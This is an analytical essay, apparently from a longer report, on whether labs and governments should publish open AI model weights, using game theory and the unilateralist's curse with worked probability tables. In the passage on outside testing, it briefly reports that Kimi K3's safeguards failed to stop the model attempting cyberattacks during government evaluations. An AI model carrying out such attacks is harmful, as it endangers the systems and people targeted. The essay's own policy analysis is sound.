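The October proposals support this second explanation. The ministry justified them partly by citing the danger of AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry did not cite political speech by foreigners or dissidents, although a government might not state that reason publicly.

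Webster also argues that because Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but didn't, its officials must not have considered them an unacceptable risk. This is probably right, but it assumes that someone senior assessed each model in time. Moonshot published K3's weights only eleven days after the model's public launch. Beijing's silence could mean that officials weren't worried, that they disagreed, or that they hadn't finished their assessment. Registration makes the last explanation less plausible for future models, so silence about those will be better evidence of what officials think.

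### A government sets the rule and the labs respond

The relation between a government and its labs can be treated as a game in two steps. The government chooses a rule, knowing roughly how the labs will react, and each lab then decides whether to publish. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Commey cites an earlier application to the timing of AI releases but does not build a game of this kind himself. He does supply a useful formula for what a private lab wants:

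lab's payoff = profit − χ × harm

Harm here means the total damage to everyone, with later damage counting for less. The symbol χ (chi) is the share of this harm that the lab itself bears, for instance through lawsuits.

A government can change the decision by attaching a cost to publication, such as paperwork, a delay, a fine or the loss of a licence. The lab then publishes only if

extra profit from publishing − χ × extra harm > cost of the rule

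Suppose three labs in one country would gain 10, 6 and 2 from publishing weights, after subtracting their share of the harm. The government can require registration, which reduces each lab's gain by 1, or a safety review, which reduces it by 4. It can also ban publication, with a penalty of 50. All three labs publish under registration, two publish under the review, and none publishes under the ban.

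The government, for its part, values having one national lab publish at 8 and each further lab at 1. It subtracts the harm that it expects from dangerous capabilities. The number of labs doesn't affect that harm, because criminals need only one good model. A review halves it by making the labs remove some of the dangerous material. The government's payoffs are then as follows:

| Expected harm without a review | Registration | Safety review | Ban | Best rule |
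|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | Registration |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Safety review |
| 20 | −10 | −1 | 0 | Ban |

If the expected harm is 6, for example, the review yields 8 for the first lab and 1 for the second, minus a remaining harm of 3.

As the models become more dangerous, the government moves from registration to review and then to a ban. With these numbers, it bans publication once the expected harm passes 18, and two labs stop at the same time, although neither has changed its mind. A forecast that treats their decisions as independent will not account for this common shock. Commey's main results also leave out common shocks, since he assumes that people find substitutes independently.

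The government's best choice can reverse if a foreign lab publishes an equally dangerous model anyway, because the harm of 20 then happens under every rule. Registration now yields −10, the review −11 and the ban −20, so the government does best to let its own labs publish. This calculation favors publication by assuming that a national model keeps its full value when a foreign one is available. Still, it shows why a ban would be more attractive to Beijing if American labs held back, and why American officials have less reason to restrain Meta while Moonshot is publishing stronger models.

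Real labs have more options than publishing or withholding. They can release a smaller model, publish before a stricter rule arrives, or remove the capability that worries officials. Moonshot may have done the last of these when it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro. It launched the model a week after the draft list appeared, so it must have made that choice before seeing the list, but possibly after hearing of the July meetings. No public evidence shows whether Moonshot was responding to the government, to its own safety concerns or to foreign criticism.

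### China is neither one player nor six

Chinese labs behave too differently for the government to be directing their model releases in any detail, though it may well welcome the harm they do to American companies. Alibaba withheld its largest model while DeepSeek published its best, and each lab set its own licence terms. A single planner pursuing influence abroad would be unlikely to have arranged this.

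Responsibility within the government is also split. The Ministry of Commerce celebrates downloads as a trade success, but it also drafts the export controls with the Ministry of Science and Technology. A separate regulator supervises chatbots at home. The Ministry of Commerce says it took account of the main companies' suggestions before it published the October list, so the labs influence the rules as well as obeying them.

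Moonshot, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax answer to the same ministries, and American chip policy constrains them as a group, so it is a mistake to count them as six independent suppliers. If each had a 10% chance of stopping weight releases this year and their decisions were unrelated, the chance of all six stopping would be one in a million. The July meetings and the October list suggest that the real chance is much higher.

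The two-step game suggests thinking of each lab as having its own gain from publishing, and of the government as setting a cost that all labs share. The differences between labs hardly matter when that cost is high. When it is low, as it was in late 2026, they determine what each lab publishes, so it makes sense to study the labs' business models one at a time.

The same is true of American labs, though Washington has so far applied pressure more selectively. In June it acted against Anthropic and asked OpenAI for restraint, because those companies had the most capable models. Meta released its weaker model, weights included, in October, but Washington may intervene when an American company next wants to publish a near-frontier model.

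## The unilateralist's curse: how well-meaning agents act too often

A harmful release might happen because a lab in a race considers only its own lead, or because a government considers mostly its own country's interests. But it might also happen even if every lab wanted only what was best for the world. The labs would disagree about what that was, and a model would come out as soon as one lab with the weights thought publishing them was a good idea.

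Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people or organisations share a goal, any one of them can take an action that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgment. The action then happens too often, because the most optimistic one will act even if the others would not.

Wild rabbits in Australia are a real example. Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

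In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to show that one group was enough to overrule everyone else, though they don't say whether the magazine was wrong.

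### The probability that somebody acts

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that each have a 90% chance of judging correctly whether a plan would help. If the plan is harmful and they judge it independently, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues use a model in which the size of the mistake can vary. Each of N agents estimates the value of an act:

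estimate = V* + d

V* is the true value of the act, which is positive if the act does more good than harm and negative otherwise. Each agent estimates V* with an error, d, that is random and independent of the other agents' errors. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. An agent carries out a harmful act only if its error is big enough to make a negative value look positive, which means larger than −V*. The probability of this is

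p = 1 − F(−V*)

The agent refrains with probability F(−V*), and all N agents refrain with that probability multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one acts is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of errors would then be below 1, so a lone agent would carry out an act worth −1 about 16% of the time.

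| Agents able to act | Chance that all refrain | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 17.8% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 96.8% |

(The paper says the probability passes 50% with four agents, but it stops just short.)

Each agent in this model is unbiased, as likely to underestimate the value of the act as to overestimate it. But the errors don't cancel out, because a pessimist can't undo what an optimist has done.

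Having more agents also makes good acts more likely. If the true value is +1, a lone agent acts 84% of the time, while at least one agent in a group of five almost always does. The group therefore misses very few good acts but carries out many harmful ones.

How much harm this causes depends on how bad the act is. An act worth −0.1 does little damage, and an act worth −3 is so obviously bad that a group of five carries it out less than 1% of the time. The expected loss for five agents is greatest at a value of about −1, where the act does substantial harm but is still easy to misjudge.

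### The winner's curse and the jury theorem

The winner's curse is a similar problem in auctions. When several bidders estimate what an object is worth, the one with the highest estimate usually wins and has probably paid too much. The problem gets worse as more people bid. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. The main difference is that bidders want a bargain for themselves, while the agents in the unilateralist's curse all want what is best for the group.

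Adding well-meaning people makes a group's decisions worse in this model, even though larger groups often judge better. Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority verdict becomes more reliable as a jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors make their mistakes independently. Averages also become more accurate as the group grows. A single estimate in the model has a standard error of 1, compared with 0.45 for the average of five.

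Suppose five agents consider an act worth −1. A majority will wrongly favour it only 3% of the time, but if any of them can act alone, at least one will do so 58% of the time. Together they have enough information to get the answer right, but when each can act alone, the outcome depends only on the highest estimate.

### Judging as if yours were the deciding vote

A rational bidder can avoid the winner's curse by estimating what the object is worth if everyone else has valued it less, and bidding accordingly. Agents who can act for a group can reason similarly.

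An agent's decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, since one actor is enough to make the act happen. The agent should therefore estimate the act's value assuming that everyone else has refrained, and their restraint is evidence against acting.

To put numbers on this, we need to know how common good acts are. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, so half of all acts are good. Suppose your estimate is 0.4. Because the errors in estimates vary as much as the true values do, you should expect the act to be worth half of that, or 0.2. If you were the only one who could act, you would go ahead.

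Now suppose one colleague can also act, and does so whenever her estimate is positive. If she has refrained, her estimate must have been negative. Given that, the expected value of acting falls from 0.2 to about −0.17, so you should refrain as well.

An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, writes the correction as Bayes' rule:

P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win)

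Here "win" means being the agent whose decision counts. The paper calculates P(win | V*) by averaging over every estimate the agent could have received. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because an agent's chance of having the highest of N estimates is 1/N whatever the act is worth. The agent has to use its own estimate too. If the estimate is x and the other agents act only above some threshold T, the probability of each possible true value is proportional to

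P(V*) × f(x − V*) × F(T − V*)ᴺ⁻¹

The first factor is how common acts of that value are. The second is how likely such an act is to produce your estimate, where f is the height of the bell curve. The third is how likely all the others are to stay below their threshold.

If everyone reasons this way, everyone becomes more cautious. But a cautious colleague's restraint is weaker evidence than a bold colleague's, so the agents don't keep raising their thresholds forever. The best common threshold maximises the average value of what the group does:

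T_opt(N) = the T that maximises ∫ V × P(V) × [1 − F(T − V)ᴺ] dV

The square bracket is the probability that at least one agent acts on something worth V. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to T is zero, which gives

∫ V × P(V) × f(T − V) × F(T − V)ᴺ⁻¹ dV = 0

This is the same calculation as before, for an agent whose estimate is exactly T. If that agent assumes that all the others' estimates fell below the threshold, it expects the act to have zero value, so it is indifferent between acting and not acting. An agent who treats its own vote as the deciding one therefore also does what is best for the whole group.

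The threshold is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. If four agents use a threshold of 1, the chance that they carry out an act worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. The chance that they carry out an act worth +1 falls only slightly, from near certainty to 94%.

The curse in its basic form therefore depends on agents ignoring what others' restraint implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that informal discussions often leave out this condition. Drawing on work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), it shows that acting on your own belief alone is generally not an equilibrium, even for agents who share a goal, because if everyone else did it, you would do better to be more cautious. But rational agents who can't communicate still do worse than they would by majority vote, because each has only one estimate.

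To make the correction, people also need to know roughly how many others could act, how often such acts turn out well, how large everyone's errors are, and whether the others are making the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this will often be infeasible.

### The principle of conformity

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes a broader rule, the principle of conformity. Under this rule, agents who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone followed the rule. It matters that everyone follows it, because if one of five agents always refrains and the other four carry on as before, the chance of a mistake in the earlier example falls only from 58% to 50%.

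Agents can follow the principle by sharing what they know, adjusting their beliefs as described above, or deferring to others when they act. The table compares these three methods for five agents, using the same assumptions.

| How the five decide | Chance of carrying out an act worth −1 | Chance of carrying out an act worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
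| Each uses the best threshold, about 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| One designated agent decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They pool their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Pooling information works best but isn't always possible. The agents may not know who the others are, or sharing the information may itself be the dangerous act, as it would be for scientists who had accidentally made an airborne form of HIV.

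People can also keep disagreeing after they have shared all their information, because they start from different beliefs. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't keep disagreeing if they start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions.

Agents can defer by holding back without changing their minds, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. Letting the tallest person decide cuts the chance of a mistake from 58% to 16%, although it gives the group only one person's judgment and nobody would accept it.

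Laws and customs are more realistic. After two studies that some people feared could help someone make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. The agreement had no legal force but may still have helped. National laws work less well for a problem that crosses borders, because each country can act alone, and the government most in favour is likely to allow what the others forbid.

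If no suitable institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Agents who can't meet can each imagine a vote, and act only if they think a majority would agree. This helps even if they overestimate how many people share their view, as long as those keenest to act realise they are unusually keen.

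It's unclear who should vote, though. The simplest electorate is everyone who could carry out the act, but some organisations never built the means because they thought the act was a bad idea, so excluding them favours its supporters. This electorate also excludes the people the act would affect. And if one of five countries intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four may reasonably refuse to let it vote.

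There are also reasons not to conform. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle of conformity might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. Armstrong (2016) replies that institutions adapt to past problems, so they may prevent much of the harm even if individuals are not perfectly rational.

### When any one agent can block

The problem also works in reverse, when one agent can block something that all the others support. In Norse myth, the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead.

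If an act needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic judgment decides. The formula is the same with the sign changed:

probability that at least one agent blocks = 1 − F(V*)ᴺ

Five well-meaning agents who each have a veto will therefore block an act 58% of the time when it is worth +1. The correction is also reversed, so an agent should assume that everyone else approves and block only if its own estimate is well below zero. The threshold is −0.54 with two agents and −1 with four.

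Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto most resolutions. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that it would get in the way of peace talks. That argument at least appealed to the common good, but many vetoes presumably reflect national interests, and Bayesian modesty would not prevent those.

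Giving every agent a veto, instead of letting any agent act alone, leads to too few acts rather than too many. In the model, a majority vote avoids both problems because it follows the middle estimate of an act's value instead of the highest or lowest.

### Do people make the correction?

People mostly don't correct for the curse, or don't correct enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some were economic games with members of the public, and others gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. In each case, everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information.

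People imposed events too often because they frequently did so when their own information made an event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

One of the games involved two boxes, one of which contained a prize. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of this experiment, sets out the rules:

- The prize is equally likely to be in Box A or Box B.
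- Each member of the group gets a private hint pointing to one of the boxes. The hint comes with a strength between 51% and 100%, which is its chance of being right.
- The group opens Box A unless at least one member chooses Box B, in which case it must open B.
- Before seeing the hint, each member decides how strong a hint towards B would have to be for them to choose B.

The deciding-vote argument gives the best threshold for this game. Write the threshold T as a fraction, and treat the strength of the hints as continuous. A member refrains with probability T² if the prize is in B, and with probability T(2 − T) if it is in A. Each other member who refrains therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by T/(2 − T), which is less than one. At the best threshold, a hint of exactly that strength leaves the odds even:

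T/(1 − T) × [T/(2 − T)]ᴺ⁻¹ = 1

For two people this gives a threshold of two thirds, and the threshold rises quickly as the group grows. The table compares it with what participants did. The participants' figures come from Baldava's straight-line approximation to the data, so they are rough, especially for large groups.

| Group size | Best threshold | Participants, one-cent prize | Participants, one-dollar prize |
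|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 80% |
| 50 | 97% | 77% | 81% |
| 100 | 98% | 78% | 83% |

The best threshold rises by 24 percentage points between a group of three and a group of a hundred, while the participants' threshold rises by about two and a half. They seem to have chosen a sensible level of confidence for a small group and then barely adjusted it for larger ones.

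If all members of a group of ten used a threshold of 76%, the group would open the wrong box in about 23% of rounds, compared with 11% at the best threshold. Real groups would probably do worse than 23%, because thresholds varied a lot between people and the least cautious member has the most influence.

In groups of three, by contrast, participants were about as cautious as they should have been with one cent at stake, and too cautious with a dollar. The size of the prize shouldn't matter here, because opening any wrong box costs the same.

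Lewis and colleagues attribute such caution to responsibility aversion. People don't want to be solely to blame if something turns out unexpectedly badly, so they sometimes decline to bring about an event that looks desirable. This usually isn't enough to cancel the curse, but it reduces excess action when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

There is separate evidence that responsibility makes people hesitate. The University of Zurich's *Deciding for others* describes research by Bao and colleagues (2026) in which people became less confident, but no less competent, when they had to decide for others.

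Fear of blame is an unreliable substitute for the correction, though. The right amount of caution increases with the number of agents, but responsibility aversion helped most when there were few of them. Fear of blame also depends on how bad a mistake would look. A person who expects praise for acting, or expects nobody to trace the damage back to them, fears blame less, but the other agents' restraint is just as strong a reason for them to hold back.

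## Does the curse describe the release of AI weights?

The unilateralist's curse partly describes the release of AI weights. Any lab with a capable enough model can make a dangerous capability available to download, nobody can undo the release, and the labs disagree about whether it would do good. But Bostrom and colleagues also assume that agents want only the common good, make independent errors and act on their own judgment. Real releases break all of these assumptions, which sometimes makes the curse worse and sometimes makes it milder.

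The examples below reuse the earlier numbers. A harmful release is worth −1, and a lab's errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single well-meaning lab publishes by mistake 16% of the time. With five such labs, at least one does so 58% of the time.

### GPT-2 as a test case

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 came close to a real test of the curse. In August, six months after the announcement, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, but nobody had yet published a language model as large as the full GPT-2. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly copied OpenAI's staged approach. AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator, noting that it was the same size as the models already public.

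Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size replica of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that many other people could do the same, since the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They also thought such models were the best tool for countering machine-written text.

Connor Leahy, who had attempted his own replication, instead kept his model private. He explained in *Addendum* that the model was imperfect but could still save someone computing power in building a better one.

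As the curse predicts, one decision to publish was enough to undo everyone else's restraint. It's less clear that the decision was a mistake, since OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November. The students' main argument also reverses the deciding-vote reasoning. Their choice hardly mattered if someone else was about to publish, so they should have focused on the case where everyone else would hold back, and asked why the others would do so.

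### Labs that gain from publishing

Agents in the model act wrongly only because they misjudge the common good, but labs also have financial motives. Suppose a lab publishes when its estimate of the public value plus its private gain is above zero. If the private gain is 1, the lab will publish a harmful model half the time, and at least one of five such labs will do so 97% of the time. A lab that sells access and would lose 1 by publishing will release the harmful model only 2% of the time. With three labs that lose by publishing and two that gain, the chance of a harmful release is 77%, and almost all of that risk comes from the two that gain.

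A lab that publishes weights for profit has an ordinary conflict of interest, which is a different problem from the curse. The lab may have judged the harm correctly, so telling it that its rivals are worried won't change its mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mixes the two problems by describing the curse as the "least cautious actor" determining the outcome. The least cautious lab may be honestly optimistic, careless or selfish, and only an honest optimist has a reason to defer to its rivals' judgment.

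It's hard to tell from outside which kind of lab one is dealing with. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, dozens of technology companies signed a letter against restricting open weights. The letter, reproduced in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that modified models are difficult to trace or reverse but argues that defenders need capable models because attackers already use AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by the company that the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

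Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate.

But people with no commercial stake can also disagree enormously. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The post estimates that such models would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic, but concludes that releasing them would probably still do more good than harm. The benefits would be outside safety research and greater public awareness, which might lower the risk of AI taking over.

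That conclusion depends on the difference between two very large and uncertain numbers, so a modest change to either would reverse it. The curse does the most damage when the errors are about as large as the value being estimated, as they are here. The author accepts this in a way, and says that a company releasing such a model on its own authority would be acting unilaterally and aggressively. An impartial third party, such as a citizens' assembly, would have to decide.

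### Shared tests and shared mistakes

Labs increasingly measure danger with similar tests and compare themselves with the same rivals. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss on practical biological knowledge. The larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. If the test misses something that matters to a real attacker, it does so for all of these models.

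The table shows how this affects five well-meaning labs. The correlation is the share of the variation in each lab's error that comes from a cause common to all five.

| Correlation between the labs' errors | At least one publishes a release worth −1 | At least one publishes a release worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 98.5% |
| 0.9 | 25.8% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

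With a correlation of 1, the five labs always reach the same conclusion, so together they err as often as a single lab would. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also removes the advantage of having several labs, because if one wrongly rejects a useful release, the others reject it too. These figures assume that the shared test is right on average, and a test that consistently underestimates danger would mislead all five labs.

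Real labs are somewhere in the middle. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practice between developers and no common standard for release. Labs that don't run the same tests can't all make the same testing error, which moves them closer to the top of the table.

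Outside testing can help with this, because public results make each lab's errors smaller and more alike. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 after its launch but before Moonshot released the weights, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it was significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. According to TechInformed, K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks. The tests were limited and preliminary, but every lab could read the results.

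### Labs watch one another

In the model of the curse, everyone decides without seeing what the others do. But a real lab often knows that a rival finished a similar AI model months ago and kept it private, so it doesn't have to imagine that others have refrained.

Suppose two well-meaning labs are deciding whether to publish, and a release is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The first lab publishes if its estimate is above zero. If it doesn't publish, the second lab can infer that the first lab's estimate was negative, and should publish only if its own estimate is above about 0.83. Compared with ignoring the first lab's decision, this reduces the chance that a release worth −1 happens from 29% to 19%, and the chance that a release worth +1 happens from 97% to 93%.

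Seeing a rival publish has the opposite effect. Many developers now judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use different baselines: their own previous model, an earlier state of the world, or competitors' models. Suppose every lab refuses to release a model that scores more than 5 points above the best open model. Five releases can still raise the open frontier by 25 points without any lab breaking its rule.

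*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that comparing a model with existing tools is the right way to find its added risk, and that most evaluations don't do this systematically. This is sound advice for a single release, but it doesn't limit the total risk added by a series of releases, because each released model becomes one of the existing tools in the next comparison. The curse therefore grows stronger over time as developers see others release their models, though it weakens when they see others hold back.

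Labs also act on guesses about their rivals, and those guesses can be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

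### Who can use a published model

The largest models need so much hardware that releasing their weights does not make them equally available to everyone. Forkast calls the difficulty of hosting K3 "a form of governance" because it limits the model to well-resourced users.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that customers pay for a service in which weights are only one part. Publishing the weights doesn't provide the tools, the computing capacity or a contractual promise that the service will work.

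The hardware needed to run a large model changes the value of a release more than it changes the curse. One lab still decides for everyone, but amateurs gain less from the release, at least at first. *The Closing Window* (2026) doubts that hardware requirements would contain a really dangerous model, because frontier models are small enough that one would very likely run on an unmonitored computing cluster. A model's size therefore weakens the curse when the main danger is many unskilled users, but does little when a few capable users are enough to cause the harm.

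### When somebody can block

Governments and chip suppliers can stop some releases, as the earlier cases of Anthropic and the Chinese labs show, but they have to act before the weights are out. *The Closing Window* suggests that authorities might still stop the spread if only a few people had the weights, though they would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

Giving actors the power to block a release introduces the reverse curse, in which the most pessimistic judgment determines the outcome. The strength of this effect depends on who can block whom. The next table assumes five labs, three in one country and two in another. Every lab and authority means well, and their errors are independent and follow the same distribution.

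| Who must approve | Chance of a release worth −1 | Chance of a release worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one lab | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A lab and its own government | 11% | 97% |
| A lab and one authority over all five | 9% | 84% |
| A lab and two authorities that can each block all five | 1% | 71% |

Separate national approval works surprisingly well. It filters out most bad releases, and a government that wrongly blocks a good one doesn't stop labs in the other country. Adding global vetoes prevents more bad releases but blocks more and more useful models. With many more countries, though, the original curse would return between governments, since a single permissive country could allow a bad release.

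The table makes real governments look better than they are, because they care most about their own citizens and may want to harm a rival. The errors in the table are also independent, but officials in both countries may well read the same test results and make the same mistakes.

A mistaken block is usually easier to repair than a mistaken release, because the lab still has the weights and can publish them later. Chip controls are an exception. If US rules prevent a Chinese lab from training its next model, the lab will have no weights to publish when officials reverse the decision.

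### More labs, less influence for each

As the number of capable labs grows, a mistaken release becomes more likely, but each lab has less power to prevent one. A lab's restraint makes a difference only if all the others hold back too.

| Labs able to publish | Chance that at least one publishes a release worth −1 | Chance that all the others hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 100% |
| 2 | 29% | 84% |
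| 5 | 58% | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

If one lab in a group of ten commits to never publishing such a model, the chance of a harmful release falls by only about 3 percentage points. The lab could reasonably think its restraint is pointless, but if all ten think so, the capability will certainly become public. Under the deciding-vote argument, each lab should therefore consider the case where all the others refrain, however unlikely that case has become.

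The curse does not apply when only one lab is able to release a model, but nobody can correct that lab's mistakes either. It will publish a harmful model 16% of the time and withhold an equally beneficial one just as often, and it will decide for everyone according to its private interests, whatever they are. The lab also remains the only one able to release the model only if it keeps the weights secure, which Meta failed to do when its first Llama model leaked to the public.

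The number of labs with a given capability tends to grow. In April 2026, very few labs could have published a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By September, Z.ai had a similar open-weight model. The first lab to reach a capability therefore has great influence over its release for a few months, and later labs have less and less. The first lab mostly decides when the capability becomes public. It has to estimate the value of publishing now instead of waiting for the next lab that thinks release is beneficial. That value can be much smaller than the capability's total harm or benefit, and might even have the opposite sign.

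### What a rival's silence is worth

If several rivals could have published a similar model and didn't, a well-meaning lab should treat that as a warning only to the extent that the rivals held back because they were worried about harm.

Assume again that a release is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. A rival that thinks only of the common good will withhold the weights 84% of the time if release is harmful and 16% of the time if it is beneficial, so its decision to withhold them raises the probability of harm from 50% to 84%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival would have withheld the weights anyway because it sells access. Its decision then raises the probability only to 54%. If four such rivals all withhold the weights, the probability rises to 65%, or less if they all relied on the same tests.

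This second case is probably closer to the situation at the frontier. Google and OpenAI keep their best models closed, yet both signed the July letter defending open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Keeping those models closed can therefore hardly count as a vote against openness in general. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, and critics accused it of protecting its business, which Amodei denied.

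A lab's decision to withhold a model is better evidence that the model is dangerous when the lab gives something up by withholding it. Anthropic never publishes its models' weights, so withholding those of Mythos Preview is weak evidence. Anthropic also restricted hosted access to the model, which is stronger evidence because it gave up customers by doing so. It is also informative when a lab that normally publishes its weights withholds one model, although the lab may only have started to charge for its best work. Sharing test results is the surest way for labs to learn about the danger, because each can then examine the evidence directly instead of interpreting another lab's motives.

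### Objections

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that people who defied their contemporaries, such as Stanislav Petrov, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have done much good. It argues that dissenters already face punishment, lost funding and the human tendency to go along with the group, so a principle of conformity would add another obstacle for the few who are right. It adds that where an act is dangerous, as with weapons technology, people already know the danger and can argue about it directly.

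Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have been good for humanity overall. They suggest that successes are easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have offset too much deference in the past. The curse would still be a problem where little holds people back. By 2026, the White House, Xi Jinping and dozens of technology companies had encouraged open weights, so a lab that publishes its weights has influential support.

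The historical examples also differ from a release of weights, which can't be undone. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, and his dissent helped prevent an irreversible act. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which they could have stopped doing if it hadn't worked. Such cases are a good reason to let people argue against the majority, but a weaker reason to let any one of them take an irreversible step.

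In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Similarly, a market needs entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless.

Armstrong himself said that this reassurance fails for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gave future AI as an example of all three. In the decade since, governments have begun to regulate AI. But publishing weights is more like putting the drug on sale than passing it to the next trial, because no later stage can reverse it. Armstrong also thought small companies had less need to worry than large ones, because regulators could more easily withdraw their products. That doesn't hold for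 weights, since a model released by two students is as permanent as one released by Meta.

In theory, rational agents correct for the curse without any new principle, but people often fail to make this kind of correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which a buyer makes an offer to a seller who knows what the item is worth. The buyer should take into account that the seller is more willing to accept when the item is worth less. In a version where ignoring this leads to overbidding, people offered 3.78 on average, while full correction gives about 3.00. In a version where ignoring it leads to underbidding, they offered 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When there was nothing to infer from the seller's acceptance, they offered 2.03, almost exactly the right amount.

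So the participants could do the basic calculation but had trouble working out what someone else's decision would reveal. Labs might do better because they have more money, time and expertise. But they also have to guess how many others could publish and why those others haven't, which the experiment's buyers did not have to do.

The objection that conformity protects incumbents is harder to answer. An essay in AI Frontiers warned that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls on speculative grounds could create "digital feudalism". The labs best able to publish powerful weights often earn the most by withholding them. If those labs decided on releases by majority vote, the arrangement would closely resemble a cartel, and they could defend it on ethical grounds.

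The principle of conformity applies to agents acting for the common good, so it doesn't require anyone to defer to such a vote. A lab should discount the opinions of rivals that profit from its restraint, as in the calculation above. Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting everyone affected take part, which would include the hospitals and small companies that want open models and the people whom misuse could harm. The principle restrains anyone who can block a release as much as anyone who can make one.

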